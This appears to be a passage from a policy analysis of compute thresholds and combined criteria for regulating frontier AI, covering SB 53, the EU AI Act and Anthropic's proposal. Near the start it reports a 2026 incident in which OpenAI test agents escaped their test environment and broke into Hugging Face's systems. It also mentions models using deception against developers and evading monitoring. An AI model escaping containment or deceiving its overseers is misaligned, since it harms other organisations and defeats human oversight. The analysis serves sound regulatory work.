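McCandlish's second piece of evidence is an incident from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledges the incident in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. McCandlish says that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone left it outside regulation.

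California gave a different reason. The state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That threshold concerns the kind of event. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what developers must report:

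- unauthorised access to a model's weights
- loss of control that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around safety controls.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the definition covers incidents that kill at least 50 people, involve chemical or biological weapons, or cause more than $1 billion in losses through theft or damage. Agents can break into another company's systems without causing harm on that scale.

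The two explanations could both be true, because a developer must report only if its model is above the compute threshold and the event is on the list. But McCandlish has little basis for knowing whether OpenAI's models were below 10²⁶, since Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures. The state's reason alone explains why the law did not apply. The incident is therefore good evidence that SB 53 was too narrow, but only weak evidence that compute failed to identify a dangerous model.

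Most of the proposed remedies therefore change what developers must report and when oversight begins. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents. OpenAI defines these narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls.

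Governor Newsom then ordered state agencies to recommend reporting rules for a wider range of incidents. Their report is called "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond" (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Under the plan, developers would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt (Wiblin), and the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters). Newsom also proposes independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

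These changes would have made a similar incident reportable only if the law covered the model. If lawmakers extend the reporting duties but still define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer whose agent did the same thing using a smaller model would not have to report it. McCandlish's proposal to lower the compute threshold addresses that gap.

### Better algorithms and data

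The compute needed for a given ability falls as developers find better algorithms and prepare better data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, February 2026) uses comparisons like this to estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to five each year.

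Other estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that nearly agree that the necessary compute halves every six to eight months. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which studied the falling price of running models. It used only data on open models, to remove the effects of competition, and adjusted for cheaper hardware, which left an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. But Ho's own best guess for all training, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

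At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers only models that reached some capability with less compute than any model before them. Among these models, the compute used to reach a given capability halves about every two months.

Part of the disagreement comes from poor data. Researchers often don't know how much compute was used to train a model, and with only a few models per trend line they can get absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold improvement a year. Some statistical models also assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at a given date. Ho reports that the economist Parker Whitfill has criticized this assumption, which may have made the growth rate in one of Ho's papers up to nine times too high.

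The estimates also measure different things. Some cover only pretraining, while the records that MIRI tracks may include models that learned from stronger ones. The higher figures are more relevant to a regulator who wants to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, because that includes the model that needs the least compute to reach it. Progress at the frontier matters more if the regulator is interested only in the first model to reach the ability.

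Small developers may benefit less than these rates suggest. In experiments that Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If other improvements also help more in larger runs, developers below a fixed threshold get smaller gains, and the threshold loses less of its value than an average rate implies. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated by five orders of magnitude to reach the size of a modern run.

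### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability for little compute once a developer has a strong base model. In a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which it thinks OpenAI built from GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining. Some of the gain came from running o1 for longer on each question, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

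In a second example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero model improved from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, through reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

This is a serious problem for a compute count while reinforcement learning uses little compute, but it becomes less serious as developers use more. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. Suppose pretraining uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reinforcement learning a tenth of that, for a total of 3.3 × 10²⁵. After two tenfold increases, reinforcement learning alone would use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, putting the model well above the American threshold. Such fast growth cannot continue for long. Ho also notes that public data on post-training compute is too limited to establish a reliable trend.

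### More computation in use

A model can solve harder problems if its user lets it think longer, make many attempts or use tools, none of which changes its training compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o3 performed much better with tools than without, and that Anthropic made Claude far better at programming by giving it access to outside tools and databases through Claude Code.

Falling prices make this more important. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models fell by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 in computing one year would cost $1,000 to $2,000 the next, and many more people could afford it.

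Training compute cannot describe everything a model might do, because that also depends on how much a user spends. A model that is harmless in the hands of someone with a budget of $10 can be useful to an attacker who spends $10,000. A regulator reviewing a plan does not yet know what customers will spend, though the developer may be able to forecast the price.

### Distillation from stronger models

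DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it was distilled from and needed only 3% as much compute. If a developer achieved the same ratio with a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP, the smaller model would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the European and American thresholds. However, DistilBERT is much simpler than current frontier models, so the reduction may be different for them.

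Leading companies have commercial reasons to do this. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus but kept it private and used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the time, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. If customers can get most of the ability from the cheaper model, the company has little reason to sell the expensive one.

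Distillation affects a compute threshold applied to models more than one applied to developers. Ho points out that it makes existing abilities cheaper but does not give a developer access to more advanced ones. Someone still has to train the stronger model that the smaller one learns from. If the same company trains both, a regulator who monitors all its training runs can find the stronger model. If another company trained it, the developer of the smaller model may never make a large run.

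The four causes overlap, so multiplying their separate effects would count some of the improvement twice. For example, estimates of algorithmic progress can include gains from distillation and better data, and o1 combined reinforcement learning with longer thinking.

### How quickly a fixed threshold loses its value

If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor g each year, the time until a developer needs only a tenth as much is

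t = ln 10 / ln g.

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a tenfold fall takes 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1, years. An ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP then takes less than 10²⁵. With Ho's best guess, the same change takes one year.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Basis | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
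| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 1 year | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 7 months | 4 × 10²² |

The last column is more worrying for regulators. After two years, the high end of Ho's range is more than 600 times the low end. The figure of 4 × 10²² is less than twice the compute that O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their experimental models with filtered data.

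President Biden's order set the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, a little over three years ago. If the compute needed for a given ability has fallen threefold a year since, a developer now needs only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match what 10²⁶ would have achieved then. Such a model isn't necessarily dangerous, because the original threshold was about four times GPT-4's compute and nobody knew what a model of that size would be able to do. But a legislature that chose 10²⁶ for the abilities it expected in 2023 now has a much looser rule.

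### Lower the line, count more or let it move

Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would add models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, probably including some of the Claude models that McCandlish described. He said that some used much less than 10²⁶, so a few may fall below even the lower threshold. The change would offset about two years of progress at threefold a year, or one year at tenfold. Even at the slower rate, a threshold of 10²⁵ today is as loose as one of 3 × 10²⁶ would have been in October 2023.

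A lower threshold also flags more harmless models, which is why Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold instead. Anthropic would limit this problem by applying the threshold only to large developers. That would exempt universities and small companies, but it would also miss any dangerous model they build.

Counting all the compute used to develop a model helps with the other reasons training compute can miss dangerous systems. SB 53 already counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. Regulators could also count the compute used to generate synthetic data and to run reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. For Microsoft's phi-4, synthetic data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget.

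Even a full count of training compute counts every operation equally, though some are more useful than others. In the example above, reinforcement learning raised the count from 3 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the compute. For those benchmarks, 3 × 10²⁶ would describe the model better. A regulator could give reinforcement learning more weight, but Epoch AI warns that researchers do not understand well enough how different uses of compute contribute to ability or affect one another.

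Distillation creates a further difficulty. If a regulator adds the parent model's 10²⁶ FLOP to the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train a smaller model from it, the smaller model exceeds the American threshold. But so would a translation tool or a spelling checker trained from the same parent. Counting the parent's compute keeps regulators from missing dangerous distilled models, but it also flags some models that plainly don't need scrutiny.

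A threshold that moves with the largest training run depends on a compute figure that developers keep secret. Suppose officials believe the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and set the threshold at a tenth of that, 5 × 10²⁵. If the largest run really used 10²⁶, the threshold should be 10²⁵, and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ would be wrongly exempted. McCandlish's disclosure shows that outsiders do overestimate these figures, so developers would have to report them confidentially.

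Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would address its weakening more directly. But officials would need to know how fast to lower it, and Ho's range is too wide to settle that. If they halved it each year while algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, it would be 25 times too high after two years. The opposite mistake would make it 25 times too low, and it would probably cover many harmless models.

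Lawmakers removed a provision from an earlier version of SB 53 that would have let California's Attorney General adjust the law's coverage by regulation, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also excluded models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Lawmakers made all three changes in response to objections from the bill's opponents, so the gaps in the law's coverage result partly from political compromise.

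| Cause | Lower the line to 10²⁵ | Count all compute | Lower the line every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | Helps for a time | No help | Helps if the rate is right |
| Reinforcement learning | Helps for a time | Helps, but undervalues it | Helps if the rate is right |
| More computation in use | Little help | No help | Little help |
| Distillation | Catches larger distilled models | Helps if the parent's run counts | Catches more distilled models |

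Combining the first two repairs would probably catch most frontier models for now, but officials would not know how much ability a user can add after release.

### Finding the frontier and ranking the models on it

Even with these repairs, compute is not a good way to rank frontier models against one another. The correlation of 0.91 calculated earlier depended on comparing models that differed in compute by up to a factor of 100,000. Among models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, differences in compute contribute a standard deviation of only 0.11 units, while differences in methods still contribute 0.25, so the correlation falls to about 0.41.

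If differences in methods follow a bell curve, we can use the same assumptions to take two models and calculate the chance that the one with more compute is more capable.

| Difference in compute | Chance that the model with more compute is stronger |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 58% |
| 3-fold | 70% |
| 10-fold | 86% |
| 100-fold | 99% |

According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although it was the stronger model. A regulator who ranked the two by pretraining compute would therefore have examined the weaker one first. Continuing the growth of earlier GPT models would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, or around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and the company could improve its models with less compute through post-training. Epoch AI researchers expected GPT-6 to need more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI's more capable models may once again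 be the ones that used more pretraining compute.

The ranking of frontier models also depends on which ability is measured. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked GPT-6 Astra first for overall capability, with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A regulator worried about hacking, which relies on programming skill, might examine Fable 5.1 first, while one concerned with general ability would start with Astra. Ranking the models by training compute could match at most one of these orders.

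Danger is even harder to rank, because it also depends on a model's tendencies, safeguards and users. If capability correlates with risk at 0.8, as in the opening section's illustration, compute correlates with risk at only about 0.33 (0.41 × 0.8) among models within a tenfold range of compute. A regulator with 100 plans could reasonably use compute to set aside the 80 smallest general-purpose models, but would need other evidence to decide which of the remaining 20 to examine first.

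## Can several criteria together do better than one?

A regulator who uses compute to exclude the smallest planned systems still has to choose which of the rest to flag, and other criteria can help. But two regulators using the same three criteria can flag very different systems if they combine the criteria differently.

### Ways to combine criteria

Suppose a regulator has three criteria, each of which misses 20% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so if one criterion misses a system, the others are no more or less likely to miss it.

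If meeting any one of the three criteria is enough for a flag, the regulator misses a dangerous system only when all three miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. All three clear a harmless system 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, so the regulator wrongly flags 27.1% of harmless systems.

If the regulator flags a plan only when it meets all three criteria, it catches 0.8³ = 51.2% of dangerous systems but wrongly flags 0.1³ = 0.1% of harmless ones.

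If two of the three are enough, the regulator misses a dangerous system when at least two criteria miss it:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

The same calculation for harmless systems gives 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. The last two columns of the table below apply these rates to the 100 plans from the opening section, ten of which are dangerous.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Dangerous plans flagged | Harmless plans flagged |
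|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion alone | 20% | 10% | 8 | 9 |
| Any of three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 9.9 | 24.4 |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% | 5.1 | 0.1 |

Flagging plans that meet at least two of the three criteria misses fewer risky systems and raises fewer false alarms than using a single criterion. Flagging plans that meet any of the three catches almost every risky system, but it flags 34 plans, and the regulator had the staff to examine only 20.

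A weighted score also takes account of how far a plan is above or below each line. For example, a regulator could flag any plan for which

w₁ × log₁₀(compute / 10²⁵ FLOP) + w₂ × log₁₀(research spending / $1 billion)

is above zero. With both weights at 0.5, a developer that spends $10 billion and plans a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP scores 0.5 × (−0.30) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.35. The regulator flags it although its compute is below the line. The drawback is that a low value can cancel a high one. If the score also included hazardous data, a group with very dangerous data could still escape because it was poor.

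Finally, a regulator can work in stages, using a cheap filter to decide which plans get a costly examination. If the filter misses 20% of dangerous systems and the examination misses 10% of those that reach it, the two together miss 28%. A looser filter reduces the misses. With "any of three" as the filter and an examination that wrongly flags 5% of the harmless systems it sees, the regulator misses 10.7% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 1.4% of harmless ones. "Two of three" misses about as many but raises twice as many false alarms. However, the staged approach requires somebody to pay for 34 examinations. Before development, these examinations would have to be reviews of trial runs and training data.

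### When criteria fail together

These results depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a technical change, such as a far more efficient way of training, that makes all three criteria useless at once. Each criterion still misses 20% of dangerous systems overall, so without the change it must miss 11.1% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2). The "any" rule now misses

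0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 10.1%,

which is more than 12 times as many as before. A regulator who checked the criteria one at a time would notice nothing wrong, because each is exactly as accurate as it was. "Two of three" suffers less, going from 10.4% to 13.1%. "All three" actually improves, from 48.8% to 36.8%, because criteria that fail together also succeed together.

The 10.1% figure is also an average of two situations. The "any" rule misses about one dangerous system in 730 if the change has not happened, and all of them if it has.

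Adding a fourth criterion that fails in the same way barely helps. The "any" rule would still miss 10.0%, and its false alarms would rise to 34.4%. A fourth criterion that misses 20% but is unaffected by the change would cut the misses to 2.0%, with the same increase in false alarms.

Overlap also limits what a weighted score can do. If two criteria each correlate with risk at 0.5, and with each other at ρ, their average correlates with risk at

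r = 1 / √(2 + 2ρ).

This is 0.71 if the criteria are unrelated but only 0.53 if they correlate at 0.8, in which case the extra criterion adds almost nothing.

### Which criteria fail for different reasons

The table gives rough judgements, based on the evidence about each criterion, of what happens to it in five situations.

| Situation | Compute | Pretraining loss | Capability forecast | Developer's spending | Planned data and design |
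|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining becomes more efficient | Fails | Works | Works with new trial runs | Weakened | Works for specialised risks |
| Reinforcement learning adds more ability | Weakened | Fails | Weakened | Works | Partly works |
| A developer distils another company's model | Fails | Weakened | Weakened | Fails | Works if the plan names the parent |
| A small group trains on hazardous data | Fails | Fails | Fails if it covers only general ability | Fails | Works |
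| A developer misreports its plans | Works if cloud records exist | Fails | Fails | Works if auditors see the accounts | Fails |

Adding spending to compute helps little, because both criteria fail when a dangerous system becomes cheap to build. Adding loss helps more, because loss falls when training becomes more efficient. But compute and loss can both miss gains from post-training, which is why thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says loss misses at least half the picture.

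Spending, capability forecasts and planned data complement one another better. At least one of the three still works in each of the five situations, as long as the plan names any parent model. The main gap is a small group that trains on hazardous data and conceals the data, because all three criteria then fail. Controlling access to the data, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, would help more in that case than adding another threshold.

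### How actual rules combine criteria

California's SB 53 uses compute alone to decide which developers have its basic duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. Its heavier duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and include following a published safety framework and sending the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The heavier tier is therefore an "all" rule with two criteria, which at the error rates above would miss 36% of dangerous systems and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. The text the California Legislature passed also applies civil penalties only to developers above the revenue threshold.

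SB 53 uses revenue only to exempt developers from duties, and no other criterion in the law covers a model that falls below the compute threshold. Sam McCandlish said, and 机器之心 also reports, that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can therefore release a frontier model to which none of these duties apply.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a different combination. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. At the same error rates, and with independent errors, this rule would miss 23.2% of dangerous systems and wrongly flag 1.9% of harmless ones. Accepting spending as an alternative to revenue brings in developers that have rich investors but no customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants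 governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as covered.

Compute is still essential in this proposal. According to the framework, dangerous models may come to need less of it, and a capability threshold may then make sense. Anthropic has since turned its ideas into a draft federal bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft.

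The most elaborate combination comes from Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, the text of a proposed ballot initiative numbered 25-0034A1. A company would have to do substantial AI research in California, reach a certain scale and have a system with frontier capabilities. For scale, it would have to meet two of six measures:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
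- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP
- more than 500 AI staff worldwide.

Until a new state commission wrote its own definition, a system would count as having frontier capabilities if it exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, passed the licensing exams of at least three professions, or worked for more than 48 hours on complex tasks without human help.

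Both lists include compute but do not require it, so a laboratory that kept its training runs small could still be covered. If the six scale measures were independent, a "two of six" rule would miss less than 0.2% of dangerous systems. But five of the six measure the size of the business, so they tend to rise and fall together, and a small group with a dangerous model might meet none of them. The exam condition may instead cover too many models, because many ordinary ones can probably pass three such exams by now.

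The initiative would also make companies report certain increases in capability, under an interim "any" rule with seven triggers. One trigger is a 20% improvement on any of several named benchmarks. A model that scores above 83% cannot improve by 20%, so this trigger would not apply to leading models until the commission named harder tests.

### The European Union's second route

The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out an "any" rule in the EU's AI Act. A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. It also counts if the Commission decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the Commission's power to designate smaller models with the thresholds in American bills.

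*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists the annex's criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the cost, time and energy of training, benchmark results, and reach, such as 10,000 registered business users. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, so they have no fixed weights and a model doesn't have to meet a minimum number of them.

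This arrangement can correct both kinds of error. The Commission can designate a dangerous model that the compute threshold missed, and a developer can argue that its model is harmless despite the compute used to train it. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The developer must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

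The second route is much less useful before development. Benchmark results and user numbers do not exist yet, and most of the remaining criteria closely follow compute. Training compute is estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, and cost, time and energy all rise with compute. A more efficient training method could therefore undermine nearly all the early criteria in the annex at once.

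### Four developers compared

The table applies these rules to four hypothetical developers. All four work in California and sell in Europe. None has trained a larger model than the one shown, and their general-purpose models can pass the professional exams.

| Developer and planned model | SB 53, basic duties | SB 53, heavier duties | EU compute threshold | Anthropic's proposal | Ballot initiative |
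|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory: 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $16 billion in AI revenue, $10 billion spent on AI research | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with no sales: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $3 billion spent on AI research | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retailer building a general chatbot: 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $100 billion in revenue but none from AI, $300 million spent on AI research | No | No | Yes | No | No |
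| Biology group: 10²⁴ FLOP, hazardous viral data, $5 million budget | No | No | No | No | No |

None of the rules covers the biology group. Lower compute thresholds would not change this in California or the EU, because both laws cover only general-purpose models. SB 53, for example, covers only models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model must meet these definitions as well as the compute threshold, as in an "all" rule. None of the rules has a separate trigger for hazardous training data, the only criterion that would have flagged this group.

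### Different criteria for different duties

*The California Report*, written by academics and policy researchers at the governor's request, sorts possible thresholds into four types, based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's test results or its effect on society. It recommends choosing the type that fits each rule's purpose, and offers no single formula. A law meant to spare start-ups might use revenue or staff numbers, one meant to prevent misuse might use tests of dangerous skills, and one addressing widespread disruption might count users.

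The report would use compute only as a first filter, if at all. It also warns against general measures of company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models, while huge companies in other industries may only be experimenting with AI. SB 53, which passed three months later, still uses total revenue, although its compute test excludes most large companies that are only experimenting with AI. Anthropic's proposal avoids this problem by counting only AI revenue and AI research.

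Kaplan argues that a complete system for pacing AI development would have to make up for the drawbacks of limits on loss. IT之家 lists what he would use instead of a single loss threshold:

- a capability index measured after post-training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking of how much AI speeds up research
- outside auditors working inside the company
- a delay before the company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor.

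The last two are safeguards rather than criteria. The other three will probably fail for fairly different reasons, because they measure different things. A capability index measures what a model can do, the evasion tests check whether people can supervise it, and the research measure estimates how soon a stronger model may arrive. Only the research measure is available before a model is built. For the other two, a regulator would have to rely on results from the developer's previous model.

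The survey by Schuett and colleagues supports using different criteria for different duties. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 experts, 268 from an OECD network on AI policy and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 took part, though not all answered every question. On the scale from −2 to 2, the experts gave these average answers:

| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
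| There should be several thresholds with different roles and metrics | 1.13 |
| Some thresholds should use capabilities and safeguards | 1.13 |
| Some thresholds should use risk estimates | 1.07 |
| Some thresholds should use other factors | 0.94 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be at least two levels of compute threshold | 0.24 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

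The experts disagreed with one another more about using training compute than about any other statement in the survey. In a separate public consultation, 26 of the 45 participants said other thresholds should complement compute, and three said compute was enough.

These answers are weaker evidence than they look. Schuett and colleagues warn that asking only about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. The experts also answered before reinforcement learning and more efficient training had made compute a much weaker criterion. The survey gives only partial guidance on how to combine criteria, because the experts did not compare "any", "all" and "two of three" rules. They did agree that a model above a compute threshold should face additional risk assessments (0.97) and that its developer should notify an independent public body (0.79), which suggests that they would consider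 a single criterion enough for these lighter duties.

### Arbitrary weights

Critics of weighted scores object that nobody knows the right weights. With equal weights in the earlier formula, a start-up that plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spends $100 million on research scores −0.26, so the regulator ignores it. With weights of 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for spending, the same start-up scores 0.03, and the regulator flags it. There are too few severe AI disasters to estimate the weights from. Researchers could fit the weights to capability results instead, but the score would then predict capability rather than risk.

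The choice of weights matters for borderline cases but less for the ranking as a whole. If two criteria vary equally widely and correlate at 0.5, a score that weights them equally correlates at 0.97 with one that weights them 0.7 and 0.3. Which criteria are included usually matters more than their exact weights.

Counting criteria still involves a judgement about how much each one matters, because it gives them all the same weight. In the ballot initiative, five of the six scale measures concern the size of the business and one concerns compute, so a count gives business size five times the weight of compute.

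### Loopholes and uncertainty

Adding criteria can also create loopholes, depending on how the criteria are combined. Under an "all" rule, a developer can avoid coverage by getting below any one threshold, so each added criterion gives it another way out. For example, a company with $2 billion in revenue that uses 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model can escape SB 53 by cutting that compute by a tenth. Added criteria make evasion harder under an "any" rule, because the developer has to get below every threshold.

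Uncertainty is harder to avoid, because a developer can calculate its compute in advance but can't calculate the result of an "overall assessment" by the European Commission. That discretion lets officials catch systems that a fixed formula would miss, but it makes the law less predictable. By contrast, SB 53 directs the officials who review its definitions to aim for simple tests that developers can apply early. A regulator can limit the uncertainty by using fixed criteria for most cases and keeping discretion for exceptions, as the EU broadly does.

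Differing state definitions add to the confusion. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites a Michigan bill that ignores compute and covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on one model. It recommends that states follow common standards so that companies do not face a dozen sets of rules. Common standards would be cheaper to follow, but a gap in them would affect every state that used them. California, New York and Illinois all use 10²⁶ FLOP, so a method that lets a dangerous model stay below that threshold would keep it outside all three laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. States could keep different criteria and still reduce developers' compliance costs by accepting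 the same reports.

### The burden on small developers

A rule that flags any system meeting at least one of several criteria will flag many harmless systems, and small developers are the least able to afford that. Suppose small developers plan 2,000 models, two of them dangerous. With three independent criteria, such a rule would wrongly flag about 540. If each flag leads to a $5,000 notice, these false alarms would cost about $2.7 million in total. If each leads to $1 million of security and paperwork, they would cost about $540 million, and many of the developers would probably give up.

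A regulator can reduce this burden by making duties depend on how many criteria a plan meets. For the 100 plans and the independent criteria used earlier, the expected numbers are:

| Criteria met | Dangerous plans | Harmless plans | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 65.6 | 0.1% |
| One | 1.0 | 21.9 | 4% |
| Two | 3.8 | 2.4 | 61% |
| Three | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

A short notice would be reasonable for plans that meet one criterion, a full examination for those that meet two, and strict security from the start for those that meet all three. One criterion may justify more than a notice if it points to a specific and very serious danger. For example, a developer that trains on data about making viruses more transmissible should face an examination even if its compute and budget are tiny.

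The scheme also needs some protection against all three criteria failing at once. If a technical change made them useless for detecting danger, all ten dangerous plans would meet none of them and would be among about 76 unflagged plans. A regulator who examined five of those 76 at random would have about an even chance of picking at least one dangerous plan. If the regulator recognised the danger, they would learn that the criteria had stopped working.

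## How scenario modelling can test a criterion before the future arrives

A regulator can measure a criterion's error rates only on systems that already exist. Suppose its records cover 100 past models, and flagging the 20 with the most compute would have caught nine of the ten most capable. To check that this wasn't luck, the regulator could fit its compute threshold to 80 of the models and test it on the remaining 20, where it would probably work too. But all 100 models come from the same few years, when developers used similar methods and differed mainly in how much compute they could afford. If the next generation differs mainly in methods, the regulator can't use these records to predict how well compute will identify the dangerous models, even if it adds more models from the same years.

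Experts disagree too much about how AI will develop to choose a criterion based on a forecast. Anson Ho's range for how fast algorithmic efficiency rises, for example, runs from twofold to 50-fold a year. Averaging the experts' opinions does not solve this, because the average can be a forecast that none of them holds. If half the experts give a 10% chance to a future in which methods matter most and the other half give it 70%, the average is 40%.

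*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, how the parts of a system affect one another, how likely different futures are, or how to value the outcomes. Choosing a criterion for AI involves all three problems. Researchers disagree about whether AI labour can replace research compute, how fast models will improve, and how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

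### Robust decision making

In their study for RAND, an American research organisation, Lempert and his co-authors address deep uncertainty with a method called robust decision making. The method is used to find an option that does reasonably well across many futures, even if that option is the best in none of them. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) still describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

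The analysts begin with four lists:

- uncertainties, which the decision-maker cannot control
- options, which the decision-maker can choose
- relationships, which determine how the uncertainties and options together produce results
- measures of success, of which there may be several if people want different things.

They turn the relationships into a computer simulation and run each option through hundreds or even millions of futures. People then suggest an option that looks promising, and the computer searches for futures in which that option does badly. If it finds any, people revise the option and the computer searches again.

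The large number of futures matters because a few well-written stories can cover a much narrower range of possibilities than they seem to. Lempert and colleagues plotted three well-known scenarios for the 21st century by economic growth and by how fast pollution per unit of output falls. One scenario ends in barbarism and another in a transformation of human values, yet all three lay close together in a small part of the range of plausible futures.

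Their test case was how to keep both economic growth and a healthy environment over the century, using policies that make pollution per unit of output fall faster. One policy, Slight Speed-Up, added a percentage point a year to that fall in both rich and poor countries. Across 121 futures, it had only mild regret when the team judged it by a measure centred on living standards in rich countries. When they used a measure that covered the whole world and included the environment, it failed badly in futures where the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell. A much stronger policy, Crash Effort, did well in those futures but was an expensive overreaction in the ones where the problem would mostly have gone away without it.

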